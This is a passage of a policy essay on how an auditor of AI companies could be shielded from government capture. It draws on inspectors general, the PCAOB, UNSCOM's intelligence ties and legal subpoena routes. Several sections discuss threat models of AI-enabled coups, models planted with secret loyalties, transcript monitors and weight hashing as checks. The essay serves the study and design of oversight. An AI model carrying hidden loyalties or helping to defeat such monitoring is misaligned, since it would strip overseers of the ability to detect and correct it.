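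Inspectors general audit government departments, so their findings often embarrass the people who can dismiss them. A public auditor of AI would mostly embarrass companies, and many presidents would be glad to have it. A president would put pressure on the auditor when he was misusing the models himself, or was close to a company that was. That might not happen often, but an auditor meant to prevent coups would matter most in that situation.

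### An auditor inside the agency

Congress put inspectors general in 12 agencies through the Inspector General Act of 1978, and more than 70 federal offices have one today. The president appoints the inspectors at the largest agencies, with the Senate's consent. The act requires the president to choose them without regard to party, based on their integrity and their ability in fields such as accounting and law.

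An inspector general works inside an agency under the general supervision of its head, who normally can't stop an audit. The heads of a few departments, including Defense and Justice, can stop one to protect national security or a few other sensitive interests, but they must then tell Congress. Such an exception would be risky for an AI auditor, because a government could claim that almost anything about frontier models concerns national security.

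Inspectors general have two of the three powers a central auditor might have. They can see their agency's records and subpoena documents from outsiders, and they can publish what they find. They don't have the third power, to halt a programme, and they can't punish anyone, so they make recommendations and refer suspected crimes to prosecutors.

Inspectors report to both the agency head and Congress. Twice a year they send the head a report, which the head may comment on but not change, and must pass to Congress within 30 days. Under the act, an inspector who finds a "particularly serious or flagrant" problem writes to the head immediately, and the head has seven days to send this "seven-day letter" to Congress. This works unless the agency and Congress both want to hide the problem.

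### What inspectors general have achieved

Lawyers for some of the inspectors dismissed in 2025 told a court that oversight work had saved taxpayers more than $90 billion in 2023, according to Face2Face Africa. That figure is probably too high, though even a small fraction of it would be a lot of money. Lawfare describes a report on the dismissed inspectors that adds savings to "potential savings". If an inspector recommends cancelling a $50 million contract, the $50 million can be included in such a total before the agency has decided whether to cancel it.

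A coup auditor would look for abuse of secret powers, and inspectors general have found that too. In December 2019 Michael Horowitz, then the Justice Department's inspector general, reported on how the FBI had obtained secret court orders to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. His staff reviewed more than a million documents and found 17 significant errors or omissions in the applications. Outsiders would have struggled to find these, because the court sits in secret and the target doesn't know about the wiretap. Horowitz also found no evidence that political bias had led the FBI to open its investigation, so both parties disliked some of his findings.

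### Dismissal

Presidents of both parties have dismissed inspectors general. Congress has responded by requiring more notice and fuller reasons.

| When | Whom the president dismissed | What the law required | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1981 | Reagan: all those in office, about 15 | Reasons to Congress | He wanted his own appointees, but later took back five |
| June 2009 | Obama: Gerald Walpin, at the agency for national service | Reasons to Congress 30 days in advance | Lost confidence; more detail after senators objected |
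| April and May 2020 | Trump: Michael Atkinson (intelligence) and Steve Linick (State) | The same | Lost confidence |
| January 2025 | Trump: 17 inspectors general | Detailed, case-specific reasons to Congress 30 days in advance | "Changing priorities", in an email to the inspectors |

Law & Crime reports that in 2022 Congress began requiring presidents to give detailed reasons for dismissing inspectors general, because of the dismissals in Trump's first term. Trump gave Congress neither notice nor reasons when he dismissed inspectors general in January 2025. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* records that they were told in a two-sentence email, and that their agencies then cut off their access to their devices, networks and buildings. The head of an AI auditor who was dismissed this way would also lose access to the evidence.

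Eight of the 17 sued. On 24 September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that Trump had broken the law and wrote, "That much is obvious", according to CBS News' *Judge won't reinstate 8 government watchdogs fired by Trump*. But she refused to reinstate the inspectors. A court orders this kind of remedy only for harm it can't repair later, for instance with money, and she didn't think losing 30 days' notice qualified. If she had reinstated them, Trump could have sent Congress his reasons and dismissed them again a month later.

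The inspectors had not appealed by late July 2026, according to the Clearinghouse's copy of the court record. Reyes had put the rest of the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided a related one. In July, 18 months after the inspectors lost their posts, she told both sides to prepare for a ruling without a trial, which could still give the inspectors back pay.

So the notice rule did very little to protect the inspectors. Even a president who obeys it only has to wait a month and explain himself, and a bad explanation has consequences only if Congress is willing to act on it. The senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee asked Trump for his reasons, and eight months later he had not replied.

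The offices survived under acting heads. Career staff kept working, and some still published unwelcome findings. The State Department was one of the agencies that lost its inspector general in January 2025. In July 2026, its inspector general's office reported that the department had problems with staffing, training and computer access as it took over foreign aid programmes, according to International Business Times UK's *Six Senior State Department Officials Leave* (2026).

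### Records and reports

The 1978 act gave inspectors general access to "all records" of their agencies, but in 2010 the FBI began withholding some files from the Justice Department's inspector general. In July 2015 the department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions the executive branch normally treats as binding, largely sided with the FBI. It concluded that laws protecting wiretaps, grand jury evidence and credit reports could limit the inspector general's access.

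Congress overruled this opinion in December 2016 with the Inspector General Empowerment Act. Inspectors now have access to records despite any other law, unless that law mentions inspectors general and expressly limits their access. This is a good model for an AI auditor, which would otherwise have to argue about trade secrets, privacy and classified contracts one law at a time. But Congress took six years to settle the dispute, and officials can still be slow to hand over records that inspectors have a clear right to see.

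In 2025 René Rocque, the acting inspector general at the Education Department, told Congress that officials there were stonewalling her investigation into the effects of staff cuts. Trump then replaced her (Government Executive, *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides*, 2025), so she could no longer follow up on her warning as inspector general.

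In August 2019 a whistleblower complained that Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate a political rival. Atkinson, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies, judged the complaint an "urgent concern", which the director of national intelligence must normally send to Congress within seven days. The Office of Legal Counsel disagreed, and the acting director withheld the complaint from Congress. The Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency, which trains inspectors and sets their standards, protested in a letter to the attorney general, according to American Oversight's *Oversight Committee Advances Bill to Abolish CIGIE, a Loss for Accountability* (2026).

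Atkinson told the intelligence committees that the complaint existed, without sending it or revealing what it said. They received it about two weeks later, and it led to Trump's first impeachment. Trump dismissed Atkinson the following April. The case is probably the best evidence that a second line of reporting can work even when the government's lawyers try to block it.

Routine reports are easier to hold up. FedScoop's *White House wants to downsize DHS inspector general office* reports that the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general had failed to post two half-yearly reports in a row. Government shutdowns may explain much of the delay, but the reports also have to go through the department's secretary, and outsiders can't easily tell which caused the delay.

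### Money

Federal bodies usually can't spend the money Congress gives them until the White House budget office releases it. On 26 September 2025 the budget office told the inspectors general's council that it would release nothing for the coming year. It said that inspectors general had become "corrupt, partisan", according to MeriTalk's *Trump administration halts funding for federal watchdog council*.

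Tammy Hull, the council's acting chair, told lawmakers that the money was still in an account the council could draw on in any year, Agri-Pulse's *Federal inspector general websites go dark as watchdog agency loses funds* reports. Such an account normally protects a body from budget fights in Congress, but it didn't protect the council from the office that releases the money.

At least 15 inspectors' websites went offline, along with their whistleblower hotlines, because the council hosted them. Many offices put up temporary sites. Collins and Grassley (2025), the Republican chairs of the Senate's appropriations and judiciary committees, had already objected, asking the budget office what legal authority it had and why it couldn't review the council while the council stayed open. In mid-November the budget office released almost $4.3 million, enough to last until 30 January, according to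 Nextgov's *Trump administration resumes funding for inspectors general hub after previously blocking it* (2025). The interruption had lasted about seven weeks.

Collins and Grassley got the money released, though neither had persuaded Trump to bring back a dismissed inspector. One likely reason is that Congress has more power over money than over appointments. The budget office needs the appropriations committee every year, but a president can dismiss an inspector without Congress's permission.

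A budget cut aimed at one office can do more lasting damage. In 2026 Bill Pulte, the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, moved to cut his inspector general's budget by more than 60 per cent, according to Talking Points Memo's *Bill Pulte Guts the IG Office That Investigated Him*. The office's staff told Congress that it would have to lose 70 to 80 per cent of its workforce and stop almost all criminal investigations. The office had earlier handled a complaint about whether officials had improperly obtained the mortgage records of Trump's opponents. After its acting head sent federal prosecutors a report on this, the administration asked him to step down. Talking Points Memo thinks the budget cut looks like retaliation. The timing is consistent with that, but it doesn't prove Pulte's motive.

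The housing agency gets its money from a levy on the mortgage companies it regulates, so Congress doesn't vote on its budget. A levy on AI companies would leave an AI auditor just as exposed to government pressure if the money passed through an official the auditor might investigate.

Smaller cuts can weaken inspectors while attracting less attention. FedScoop reports that inspectors general's offices have lost nearly 1,500 staff since 2024. For 2027, the White House proposed cutting 85 posts from the Homeland Security inspector general's office while the department's budget grew by 5.7 per cent.

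### Empty posts and friendly appointees

A president can also leave an inspector's job vacant. The State Department had no confirmed inspector general for more than five years from January 2008, including all of Obama's first term. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2025) found in November that most of the posts Trump had emptied that January had been vacant for over eight months.

An acting inspector can do most of the work but is in a weaker position, because the president can replace an acting inspector without the Senate's consent, and someone who hopes for the permanent job has a reason to avoid offending him. By November 2025 Trump had replaced acting inspectors at five agencies, according to Nextgov. But the 2022 law requires an acting inspector chosen by the president to have significant experience in an inspector general's office, so he can't simply appoint a political aide.

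A US president can nominate a political ally as a permanent inspector general if the Senate agrees. Cheryl Mason was a senior adviser to the secretary of veterans affairs before the Senate confirmed her as the department's inspector general. The Inspector General Act of 1978 requires inspectors general to be chosen without regard to party, but that requirement seems to have had little force here, since only the Senate can enforce it.

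A government can weaken an auditor by having it help to carry out policy, because the auditor will then find it hard to judge that policy afterwards. Mark Greenblatt, a former inspector general of the Interior Department, makes this argument in The Daily Beast's *Trump Is Turning Government Watchdogs Into MAGA Lapdogs*. He reports that the health department's inspector general wrote to state officials threatening to cut off their funding and praising Trump's leadership. The Labor Department's inspector general and its acting secretary jointly directed banks to freeze nearly $1 billion in unspent unemployment money. Greenblatt isn't a neutral witness, since Trump dismissed him, and fighting fraud is part of an inspector's job, but his argument is right. Arthur Andersen had the same difficulty when it audited deals it had helped Enron to design.

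A president who wants to keep an auditor quiet is probably better off appointing a friendly inspector than leaving the post empty. A vacancy prompts questions from Congress, whereas a friendly inspector can keep publishing reports while dropping the awkward ones. *From Watchdogs to 'Lapdogs'* (Katz, 2026) describes cancelled reports and deleted web pages at the offices of inspectors general.

### The case for letting presidents dismiss them

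The Constitution gives "the executive power" to the president, and voters can hold him responsible only if he controls the officials who use it. An inspector general whom nobody could dismiss might harass honest officials, pursue a political grudge or do the job badly for years. The government argued in court that limits on removing inspectors general interfere with the president's power. Florida and Eric Soskin, a former inspector general of the Transportation Department, each filed a brief supporting the government.

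Supervision of inspectors has also been poor. The Government Accountability Office found that the council of inspectors general often failed to meet requirements when it investigated allegations against inspectors. Supporters of a House bill to abolish the council cited this finding (Newhouse, 2026, *Inspector general group would be axed under new House GOP bill*). The bill would move the council's work to the White House budget office, which had recently cut off the council's funding. A House committee approved the bill in the summer of 2026, but by late September the full House had not scheduled a vote. The finding is a good reason to reform the council, but it's hard to see how putting a president's own staff in charge would make inspectors better at investigating his administration.

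The Supreme Court accepted much of the constitutional argument on 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, although the law let him remove commissioners only for reasons such as neglect of duty. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Court struck down this limit by six votes to three and overruled a 1935 precedent. The majority reasoned that the president must be free to dismiss officials who make binding rules, decide cases and sue people on the government's behalf, because they are using his power.

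The three dissenting justices replied that the Constitution doesn't mention removal and that independent agencies go back to 1887. They also objected that the majority had exempted the Federal Reserve. In a separate case decided the same day, the Court let the Reserve's governors keep their protection from removal because of the institution's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI auditor would lack.

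*Slaughter* makes it much harder to defend limits on the grounds for dismissing an inspector general, such as a rule that allows dismissal only for misconduct. The Court didn't directly decide whether Congress may require a president to give notice and reasons first, because that requirement delays a dismissal without limiting the grounds for it. The Court also left open how far Congress can protect lower-ranking officials whom an agency head appoints.

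### What happened to the PCAOB

The PCAOB looks more independent than an inspector general because it is a private body funded by its own levy. Its staff aren't civil servants, and Congress meant its members to be hard to remove. The SEC could dismiss them only for serious misconduct or failure to do their job, and people generally believed that the president could dismiss SEC commissioners only for similar reasons.

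An accounting firm that the board had criticised joined a lawsuit against this arrangement. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that two layers of protection from dismissal left the president with too little control. It removed the inner layer, so the SEC could dismiss board members whenever it liked, and left the rest of the board's structure in place. *Slaughter* has probably now removed the outer layer too, which would let a president dismiss SEC commissioners until the SEC did what he wanted with the board.

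The SEC has used its power under presidents of both parties. It replaced the entire board in the winter of 2017–18 under its chairman Jay Clayton, who now leads the White House's AI task force. In 2021, under President Biden, it dismissed that board's chair. Erica Williams, who had led the board since 2022, left in July 2025 at the request of a new SEC chairman, Paul Atkins. By early 2026 the SEC had appointed a new chair and several new members to the board.

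Abolishing the board itself was harder. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have done so and given the board's duties to the SEC. The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, found that this provision didn't belong in a budget bill, and the final law left it out. The board kept its levy and went on inspecting audits, but an ordinary bill to abolish it wouldn't face the same obstacle.

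The last three administrations each replaced the board's leaders early on, for reasons that had nothing to do with a coup, even though accounting inspections rarely threaten a president. The head of an AI auditor set up the same way could expect to keep the job for about as long as the president who approved of them stayed in office, even if no one was plotting to seize power.

### What would protect a public AI auditor?

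Any law would improve on the voluntary White House Accord, or on CAISI, whose mandate the commerce secretary could change without asking Congress. But after *Slaughter*, a law probably can't protect the head of a federal AI regulator with power over companies from being fired.

An auditor that belonged to Congress might avoid this problem. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote in *Slaughter* that Congress may set up independent agencies "to assist it with its functions", according to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*. The Government Accountability Office is already such an agency. The president can't dismiss its head, who serves a single 15-year term.

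An auditor that answers to Congress, however, couldn't have much power to stop anything. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the law. The auditor could therefore inspect companies' AI use and publish what it found, but a regulator under the president would decide whether to halt a training run or seek a fine. The auditor might not even be able to force companies to let it in. According to the Congressional Research Service, the *Slaughter* majority said that an agency uses executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties. A court might decide that continuous, compulsory inspection of an AI company fits that description. The best counterargument is that Congress can already demand documents to help it write laws, but no court has considered anything this intrusive.

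The Government Accountability Office, Congress's own auditor, also depends on Congress for money. In 2025 House appropriators proposed cutting its budget by almost half, though the cut did not become law.

If the auditor has to sit in the executive branch, its designers should assume that a president will dismiss its head, and they should try to limit the effect. The law could name a senior member of the auditor's staff as automatic replacement. Companies could keep sending their logs without the auditor's leadership having to renew a request. The auditor could send its findings to Congress and the agency head at the same time, so that nobody could hold back a report while claiming to review it.

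The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could still restrain agencies through voting rules, such as requiring at least one minority-party member to agree before a commission acts. This would stop a president from using most regulators as he liked. It could backfire with an auditor, because a president who is hiding something wants the auditor to do nothing. A better rule would let any one commissioner open an inquiry and require a larger majority to close it. It is uncertain whether the courts would allow this after *Slaughter*, but the rule restricts how the commission works and leaves the president free to dismiss its members.

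Speed would matter more for a central AI auditor than it does for ordinary inspectors. A new inspector general can still audit last year's contracts, so a long vacancy delays the discovery of fraud but doesn't always prevent it. But suppose a coup plot takes four months from the first secret training run to the model's first use. A seven-week loss of funding would cover almost half of the plot, and an eight-month vacancy would cover all of it. A lawsuit that takes 18 months would end more than a year too late. Protections that depend on a court or a new law are therefore much less useful against a coup than protections that work automatically.

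All of these arrangements rely on somebody in Congress wanting to read the reports. A majority loyal to the president may ignore them, as it could an inspector general's. The law could reduce this risk by requiring that every serious finding go to senior members of both parties, and by letting minority members call the auditor to testify in private. Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, so a finding that congressional leaders ignored in 2026 might get a hearing within months, though even that could be too late if the finding concerned a planned coup.

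## Can a government use an auditor's access for its own purposes?

A government may prefer to use an auditor's access rather than disable the auditor, since disabling it would also lose whatever the auditor could have found out for the government. The United States did this to some extent with the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), which inspected Iraq's weapons from 1991 to 1998. Iraq was a hostile state that had just lost a war, so it is a poor comparison for an AI company. UNSCOM is a closer match for a central auditor, because it had a legal right to go almost anywhere but needed governments' help to use that right.

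### Why weapons inspectors worked with spies

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to declare and give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, handled the nuclear part and UNSCOM handled the rest. Other countries could not buy Iraqi oil until Iraq complied. Hans Blix, who ran the IAEA at the time, told Britain's Iraq Inquiry (2010) that people had expected this pressure to make Iraq declare everything quickly. Instead, Iraq denied until 1995 that it had ever had a biological weapons programme.

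UN inspectors in Iraq often reached a suspected site and found it empty. David Kay, who led some of the first inspections, says in Frontline's *Spying on Saddam* (1999) that he doubts he would have found anything without satellite photographs and other intelligence. The UN had nobody who could interpret spy-plane photographs, so UNSCOM borrowed specialists, most of whom worked for intelligence agencies. Kay called this "a bargain with the devil" because the agencies would eventually use the access for their own missions.

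Governments also lent and paid most of UNSCOM's professional staff. The deputy chairman was always an American. Charles Duelfer, who came from the State Department and held the post from 1993, said that people saw him as a link to the US government (Sutterlin, 2000, *Interview with Charles Duelfer*).

### The eavesdropping that US officials confirmed

Scott Ritter, an UNSCOM inspector and former US Marine intelligence officer, suggested in 1995 that inspectors carry radio scanners into Iraq, and UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekeus, approved. In 1996 and 1997 inspectors recorded the coded messages of Iraqi security forces and sent the recordings to Britain, Israel and the United States for decoding. This helped UNSCOM learn how Iraq hid its weapons. But the units that hid the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein and used the same encrypted frequencies for both jobs, so anyone listening for information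 about weapons also learned about his security.

According to a Washington Post article of 8 January 1999, which Klevnas copied to a mailing list in *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*, the United States took over the operation in March 1998 and installed automatic equipment that sent intercepts to its National Security Agency (NSA). The equipment recorded only the frequencies that interested the NSA. US officials said they gave UNSCOM everything relevant to its work and kept the other material, which they called a bonus of little value.

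UNSCOM couldn't check this because Washington controlled the flow of data. At one point UNSCOM officials became so suspicious that the Americans let them visit the NSA and inspect raw material. The problem predated the takeover. Gellman (1999), in the Washington Post, quotes a September 1996 memo in which Ekeus complained to the CIA's director that UNSCOM had been denied the data from three of its own missions.

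The US government also decided who at UNSCOM could read the intercepts, and allowed only Duelfer and Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who had succeeded Ekeus. It excluded Ritter, who had conceived the operation, citing his marriage to a Russian and an investigation into whether he had given secrets to Israel. Ritter resigned in August 1998 and accused the United States of withholding crucial intelligence from UNSCOM. US officials said they had cut off only Ritter.

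A government can gain a great deal from an auditor's access while staying within an arrangement the auditor accepted. Ekeus approved the first missions, and in early 1997 he told Security Council members that tracking weapons might also reveal information useful for tracking Saddam.

### The eavesdropping that remains disputed

The more serious allegation appeared on 2 March 1999. UNSCOM had cameras at distant Iraqi sites, and from 1996 it sent their pictures to Baghdad through a chain of radio relays. According to Gellman (1999), the Americans who built the relays were intelligence operatives and hid antennas inside them to pick up Iraqi army communications that had nothing to do with banned weapons. Ekeus and Butler didn't know, though Gellman's sources said the CIA had told Duelfer so that UNSCOM's staff wouldn't interfere.

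Gellman relied on anonymous officials and documents describing the operation. US spokesmen declined to confirm or deny it. Ekeus doubted the story because Iraqi agents were always taking the relays apart and should have found anything odd. Butler told Scoblic (1999), in *The Lessons and Legacy of UNSCOM*, that people had made a credible case that something like it had happened, but added, "I cannot know what I didn't know."

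Butler denied letting the United States use UNSCOM for spying. He said he had approved some technical help, refused other offers and reduced the commission's use of intelligence during his term. He also knew that staff from countries other than the United States were passing reports to their own governments. He considered this a minor abuse, but it suggests that lending staff was a fairly common way to get information out of UNSCOM.

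Ritter made the broadest claims. According to Shenon's *CIA Was With UN in Iraq for Years* (1999), Ritter's book said that the inspection teams had included CIA paramilitary operatives and that a coup attempt against Saddam in June 1996 coincided with an inspection. The timing doesn't show that inspectors helped the plotters. The Nation's *Whistleblower’s Trill on Iraq* also notes that Ritter had organised much of UNSCOM's covert work himself, which makes his account harder to weigh.

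### What replaced UNSCOM

Iraq had already blocked the inspections in 1998, and these reports badly damaged UNSCOM's chances of going back. Iraq had said for years that the inspectors were spies, and American officials had now confirmed a small part of this. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* cites press reports that the intercepts had helped the United States choose targets for its airstrikes in December 1998.

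In December 1999, the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which Blix led. Its organisational plan, in United Nations (2000), made most staff UN employees, whom the UN Charter forbids to take instructions from any government. Only the chairman or one designated office could receive intelligence, which had to flow "one-way only". Blix also stopped using an American base in Bahrain, where UNSCOM's inspectors had gone for briefings before and after their visits.

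The one-way rule was looser in practice. The plan allowed dialogue with governments that supplied intelligence, and Blix told the Iraq Inquiry that his staff probably told those governments whether a tip had led to anything. The Institute for Science and International Security argued that refusing to send governments any information would be a mistake, because inspectors who found suspicious equipment routinely asked the country that had supplied it for details.

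UNMOVIC's independence didn't give it much influence over what governments did. Its inspectors worked in Iraq from November 2002 until 18 March 2003, two days before the American-led invasion. Blix believed the war needed a further Security Council decision, but the Council never made one.

### Two other inspectorates

The IAEA had its own experts and didn't have to borrow a whole staff. It also had a much clearer rule on sharing information than UNSCOM did. Its standard agreement with countries that have given up nuclear weapons forbids it to pass what it learns in inspections to any state, organisation or person. The only exceptions are for agency staff who need the information and for the agency's Board of Governors, and only as far as the agency's work requires. But the board consists of member states, so some governments still have a way to see what inspectors have found. The rule also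 can't stop an inspector from secretly reporting home, as Blix admitted when he said the IAEA would not have tolerated such people "if we had known it".

Strict rules about information don't protect the person in charge of enforcing them, either. José Bustani was the first head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. In April 2002 its members voted 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions, to remove him at a special meeting that the United States had pushed for. The United States accused him of mismanagement. Bustani said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, which would have sent his inspectors there while the United States was making its case for war. In July 2003 an international labour tribunal ruled his dismissal unlawful and awarded him damages, but by then the organisation had a new head and the war had begun. The tribunal did not have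 to decide which account of the US motive was true.

### Could a private auditor refuse to hand over its data?

If an AI auditor is a private American firm, a government that wants its records could demand them instead of planting someone inside. The table shows the main kinds of legal demand. No court has applied the laws behind them to an AI auditor.

| Demand | What it can obtain | Does it reach an auditor? | May the auditor tell anyone? |
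|---|---|---|---|
| Grand jury subpoena | Records relevant to a possible federal crime | Yes | Usually, because the secrecy rule doesn't bind witnesses |
| National security letter to a communications provider | Names, addresses and billing records, but no contents | Only if the auditor counts as a provider | Its lawyer and people needed to comply, if the FBI certifies that disclosure would be dangerous |
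| Directive under section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act | Help with collecting the communications of foreigners abroad | Possibly, under the wording of 2024 | Very few people; it can challenge the directive before a secret court |
| Business records order under the same act | Records of carriers, hotels, storage facilities and vehicle rental firms | Probably not, since Congress let a much broader version lapse in 2020 | Its lawyer and people needed to comply |

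A subpoena is the most straightforward way for a government to use an auditor's access. A court can cancel a subpoena that is "unreasonable or oppressive", but this is difficult to prove because a grand jury may investigate merely to satisfy itself that nobody has broken the law. The auditor's promise of confidentiality to an AI company wouldn't be a defence. In *United States v. Arthur Young & Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court refused to shield an accounting firm's working papers from the tax authorities. It reasoned that an outside auditor is a "public watchdog" and can't claim the protection that a client's own lawyer has. An AI auditor that advertised its independence would probably face the same argument.

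Section 702 is harder to assess. In 2024 Congress extended it to service providers with access to equipment that may store or transmit communications. An auditor that connects to an AI company's servers might fit that description, but a court would have to decide whether a chatbot conversation legally counts as a communication. Congress also set this version to expire in April 2026, so an auditor's exposure depends on which version is in force.

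The auditor could therefore contest a demand but would have to comply if it lost. It could normally tell the AI company about a subpoena, and the company could then send its own lawyers to court. But a secret order might prevent the auditor from telling the company or even its own oversight board. US law lets recipients of secret orders publish how many they get, but only in broad bands such as 0 to 249, so a reader couldn't tell whether the auditor had received 200 orders or none.

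Even without an auditor, the government could serve the same orders on the AI companies. An auditor makes the records easier to get, since one demand could cover every leading company. The auditor might also resist less than the companies would, because the customers and trade secrets are not its own.

A public auditor could be even more exposed. An official in another department might ask for the data informally, and the auditor's director might want to please the president. The best protection would be a law that forbids using the data for anything but audits and exempts it from subpoenas. US census returns have similar protection, but Congress suspended it during the Second World War, and in 1943 the Census Bureau gave the Treasury names and addresses of Japanese Americans around Washington. A future Congress could also suspend the protection for audit data, which is another reason for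 an auditor to delete old logs.

### Lending staff and granting clearances

The other two routes require no legal demand. A new AI auditor would be short of people who can investigate a sophisticated intrusion, and intelligence agencies, which have many, could lend it some. A lent official who expects to return to their agency in two years has a reason to stay on good terms with it, and could report back without copying a file. To prevent this, UNMOVIC employed its own staff, though that costs more and takes longer.

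An auditor that inspects government contracts would also need security clearances, which the executive branch grants and withdraws. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a clearance, and courts have since mostly been reluctant to second-guess these decisions. A president could use clearances to choose who inspects his administration without dismissing anyone. In April 2025 Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of the federal cybersecurity agency who had contradicted his claims about the 2020 election. He also suspended clearances at SentinelOne, the company where Krebs worked. An auditing firm that could lose all its classified work this way would hesitate to criticise the president.

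### What a government could learn from the logs

A government could pass research methods from the usage logs to a favoured contractor. The logs would also show who was speaking to whom, because employees use models to draft complaints to regulators, letters to members of Congress and notes for meetings with journalists. A single search could list the employees at the leading companies who had used a model to prepare criticism of the government.

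Customers' conversations would be much more revealing. Political campaigns, newspapers and law firms that sue the government all use these models, and a record of their questions could disclose their strategy before they acted on it. An auditor of internal use wouldn't need most of this material, but some would still appear in the records it audits, for example when an employee asks an AI agent to investigate a customer who may have broken the rules.

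If the auditor searches a week of logs for secret training jobs, somebody who controls the search program could add a senator's name to the search terms. The auditor's report on training jobs would look the same, just as UNSCOM's camera pictures would have looked the same if the relays also contained hidden antennas. The log of the auditor's own activity would therefore have to cover every search, and whoever reads it would also have to be independent of the government.

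### When the auditor can't look at the government

A government could also insist that the auditor have no access to its classified use of AI. Some secrecy is justified, since a log of military planning could get people killed if an enemy obtained it. But heads of state and military officials are among the people who could attempt an AI-enabled coup, and a complete exemption would let them prepare one without the auditor seeing it.

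Access to the companies wouldn't fill this gap, because they often can't retain data from government work, and the government may have the only logs of a model running on a classified network. The Government Accountability Office, which looked like the safest place for a public auditor, is also limited. It can normally sue an agency that refuses to give it records, but not over activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence.

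An auditor could check whether a military is running a model the auditor has tested, without reading about any missions. A company can compute a "hash" of a model's weights, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one number in the file. Suppose the auditor has tested a model for secret loyalties and recorded its hash. A cleared inspector could compute the hash of the copy on a military network and compare the two. If they differ, somebody has changed the model, and the inspector can ask who approved the change.

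This would catch a loyalty added after the tests, but not a general who gives an unmodified model illegal orders. A military that often retrains its models would also have to send each new version for testing. Somebody still has to read at least some of the classified logs. US law already lets the president limit notice of the most sensitive covert actions to eight members of Congress, normally four from each party. A similar group could receive reports on classified AI use from a small team of cleared inspectors. The president's opponents would then know if he had refused the team access, even if they couldn't say so in public.

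### How much government help is worth having

An auditor that avoided governments altogether would need another way to deal with a company that refused to cooperate. In September 1991 Iraq held UNSCOM inspectors in a car park for four days because they wouldn't give up photographs of nuclear documents. Iraq let them leave with the evidence after the United States threatened to use force. Blix thinks an American military build-up was the main reason Iraq readmitted inspectors in 2002. An AI auditor would need courts and fines rather than armies, but it would still depend on the state for them.

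Governments know things that an auditor can't find out for itself, such as whether a foreign intelligence service has recruited an engineer at an AI company. UNMOVIC's rule seems a sensible way to use this knowledge, with tips coming in through one office and the auditor deciding whether to act on them. A false tip could still send inspectors after a company the president disliked, so the auditor should record every tip and what came of it.

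An AI auditor couldn't follow the one-way rule completely, because it would have to tell somebody if it found a plot. But it could send a brief warning without handing over the raw logs. A prosecutor who wanted more could then seek a warrant for particular records from the company. That is slower than giving the government a copy of everything, and a few days might matter in an emergency, but it still seems better than permanently letting officials search for whatever they like.

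None of these rules would have stopped UNSCOM from installing equipment with antennas hidden inside. Gellman reports that some of its technical staff noticed bursts of radio signals from the ground when American spy planes flew over, but couldn't identify the source. An AI auditor that borrows search software or secure computers from a government would need its own engineers, able to take them apart.

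## Is one auditor safer than several?

A second auditor could take apart the first one's equipment and look for hidden antennas, but it would also hold a second copy of the companies' secrets. How many auditors to have depends partly on that trade-off, and also on how they divide the work and whether they are really separate from one another.

### The case for a single auditor

A single auditor keeps one archive, so spies have fewer computers to break into and fewer inspectors to recruit. It can also compare companies. Suppose the monitors at three companies each flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and the monitor at a fourth company of similar size flags 500. The fourth company may have unusually well-behaved agents, or its monitor may be broken. An auditor who saw only that company might not realise that 500 was unusually low.

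AI auditing is also short of experts. If three auditors divided them among themselves, each might lack someone who could follow a company's newest training methods. Aubert and Laffont (2000), in *Multiregulation in developing countries*, discuss a similar shortage in industries such as electricity and telecommunications. They advise countries with few trained regulators to start with centralised regulation and simple rules, and to decentralise partly once regulation becomes more sophisticated.

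Companies also can't shop for a lenient auditor if there is only one. But they couldn't shop among several either if someone else assigned the auditors, as happens in Gujarat, which weakens this argument for a single auditor.

### The case for several

A company with only one auditor can evade scrutiny by corrupting that auditor. If there are two, the company has to corrupt both, and each auditor knows that the other may publish whatever it leaves out.

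Outsiders could also judge the auditors by comparing them. If two teams examined the same company and one found twelve problems while the other found two, somebody should ask why. Aubert and Laffont note that comparisons are much less reliable when regulators oversee different firms, because the firms may differ in ways nobody can observe.

They add that centralised systems tend to have more volatile results, because so much depends on one decision-maker's ability. A good selection process can turn this into an advantage. But a government would probably choose the head of a public AI auditor, and the turnover at the top of the PCAOB suggests that even a very good choice might not last.

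### A model with invented numbers

Suppose the companies have a 20 per cent chance of capturing any given auditor, each auditor has a 5 per cent chance of leaking, and all these chances are independent. Suppose also that every auditor sees everything at every company, so a plot stays hidden only if every auditor is captured.

With two auditors, the chance of that is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.95², or 9.8 per cent.

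Now add a 10 per cent chance of pressure that captures every auditor at once. A president might dismiss all their heads, for example. The chance of total capture with n auditors becomes

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2ⁿ.

| Auditors | All captured, no shared pressure | At least one leak | All captured, with shared pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 28% |
| 2 | 4% | 9.8% | 13.6% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 14.3% | 10.7% |
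| 5 | 0.03% | 22.6% | 10.03% |

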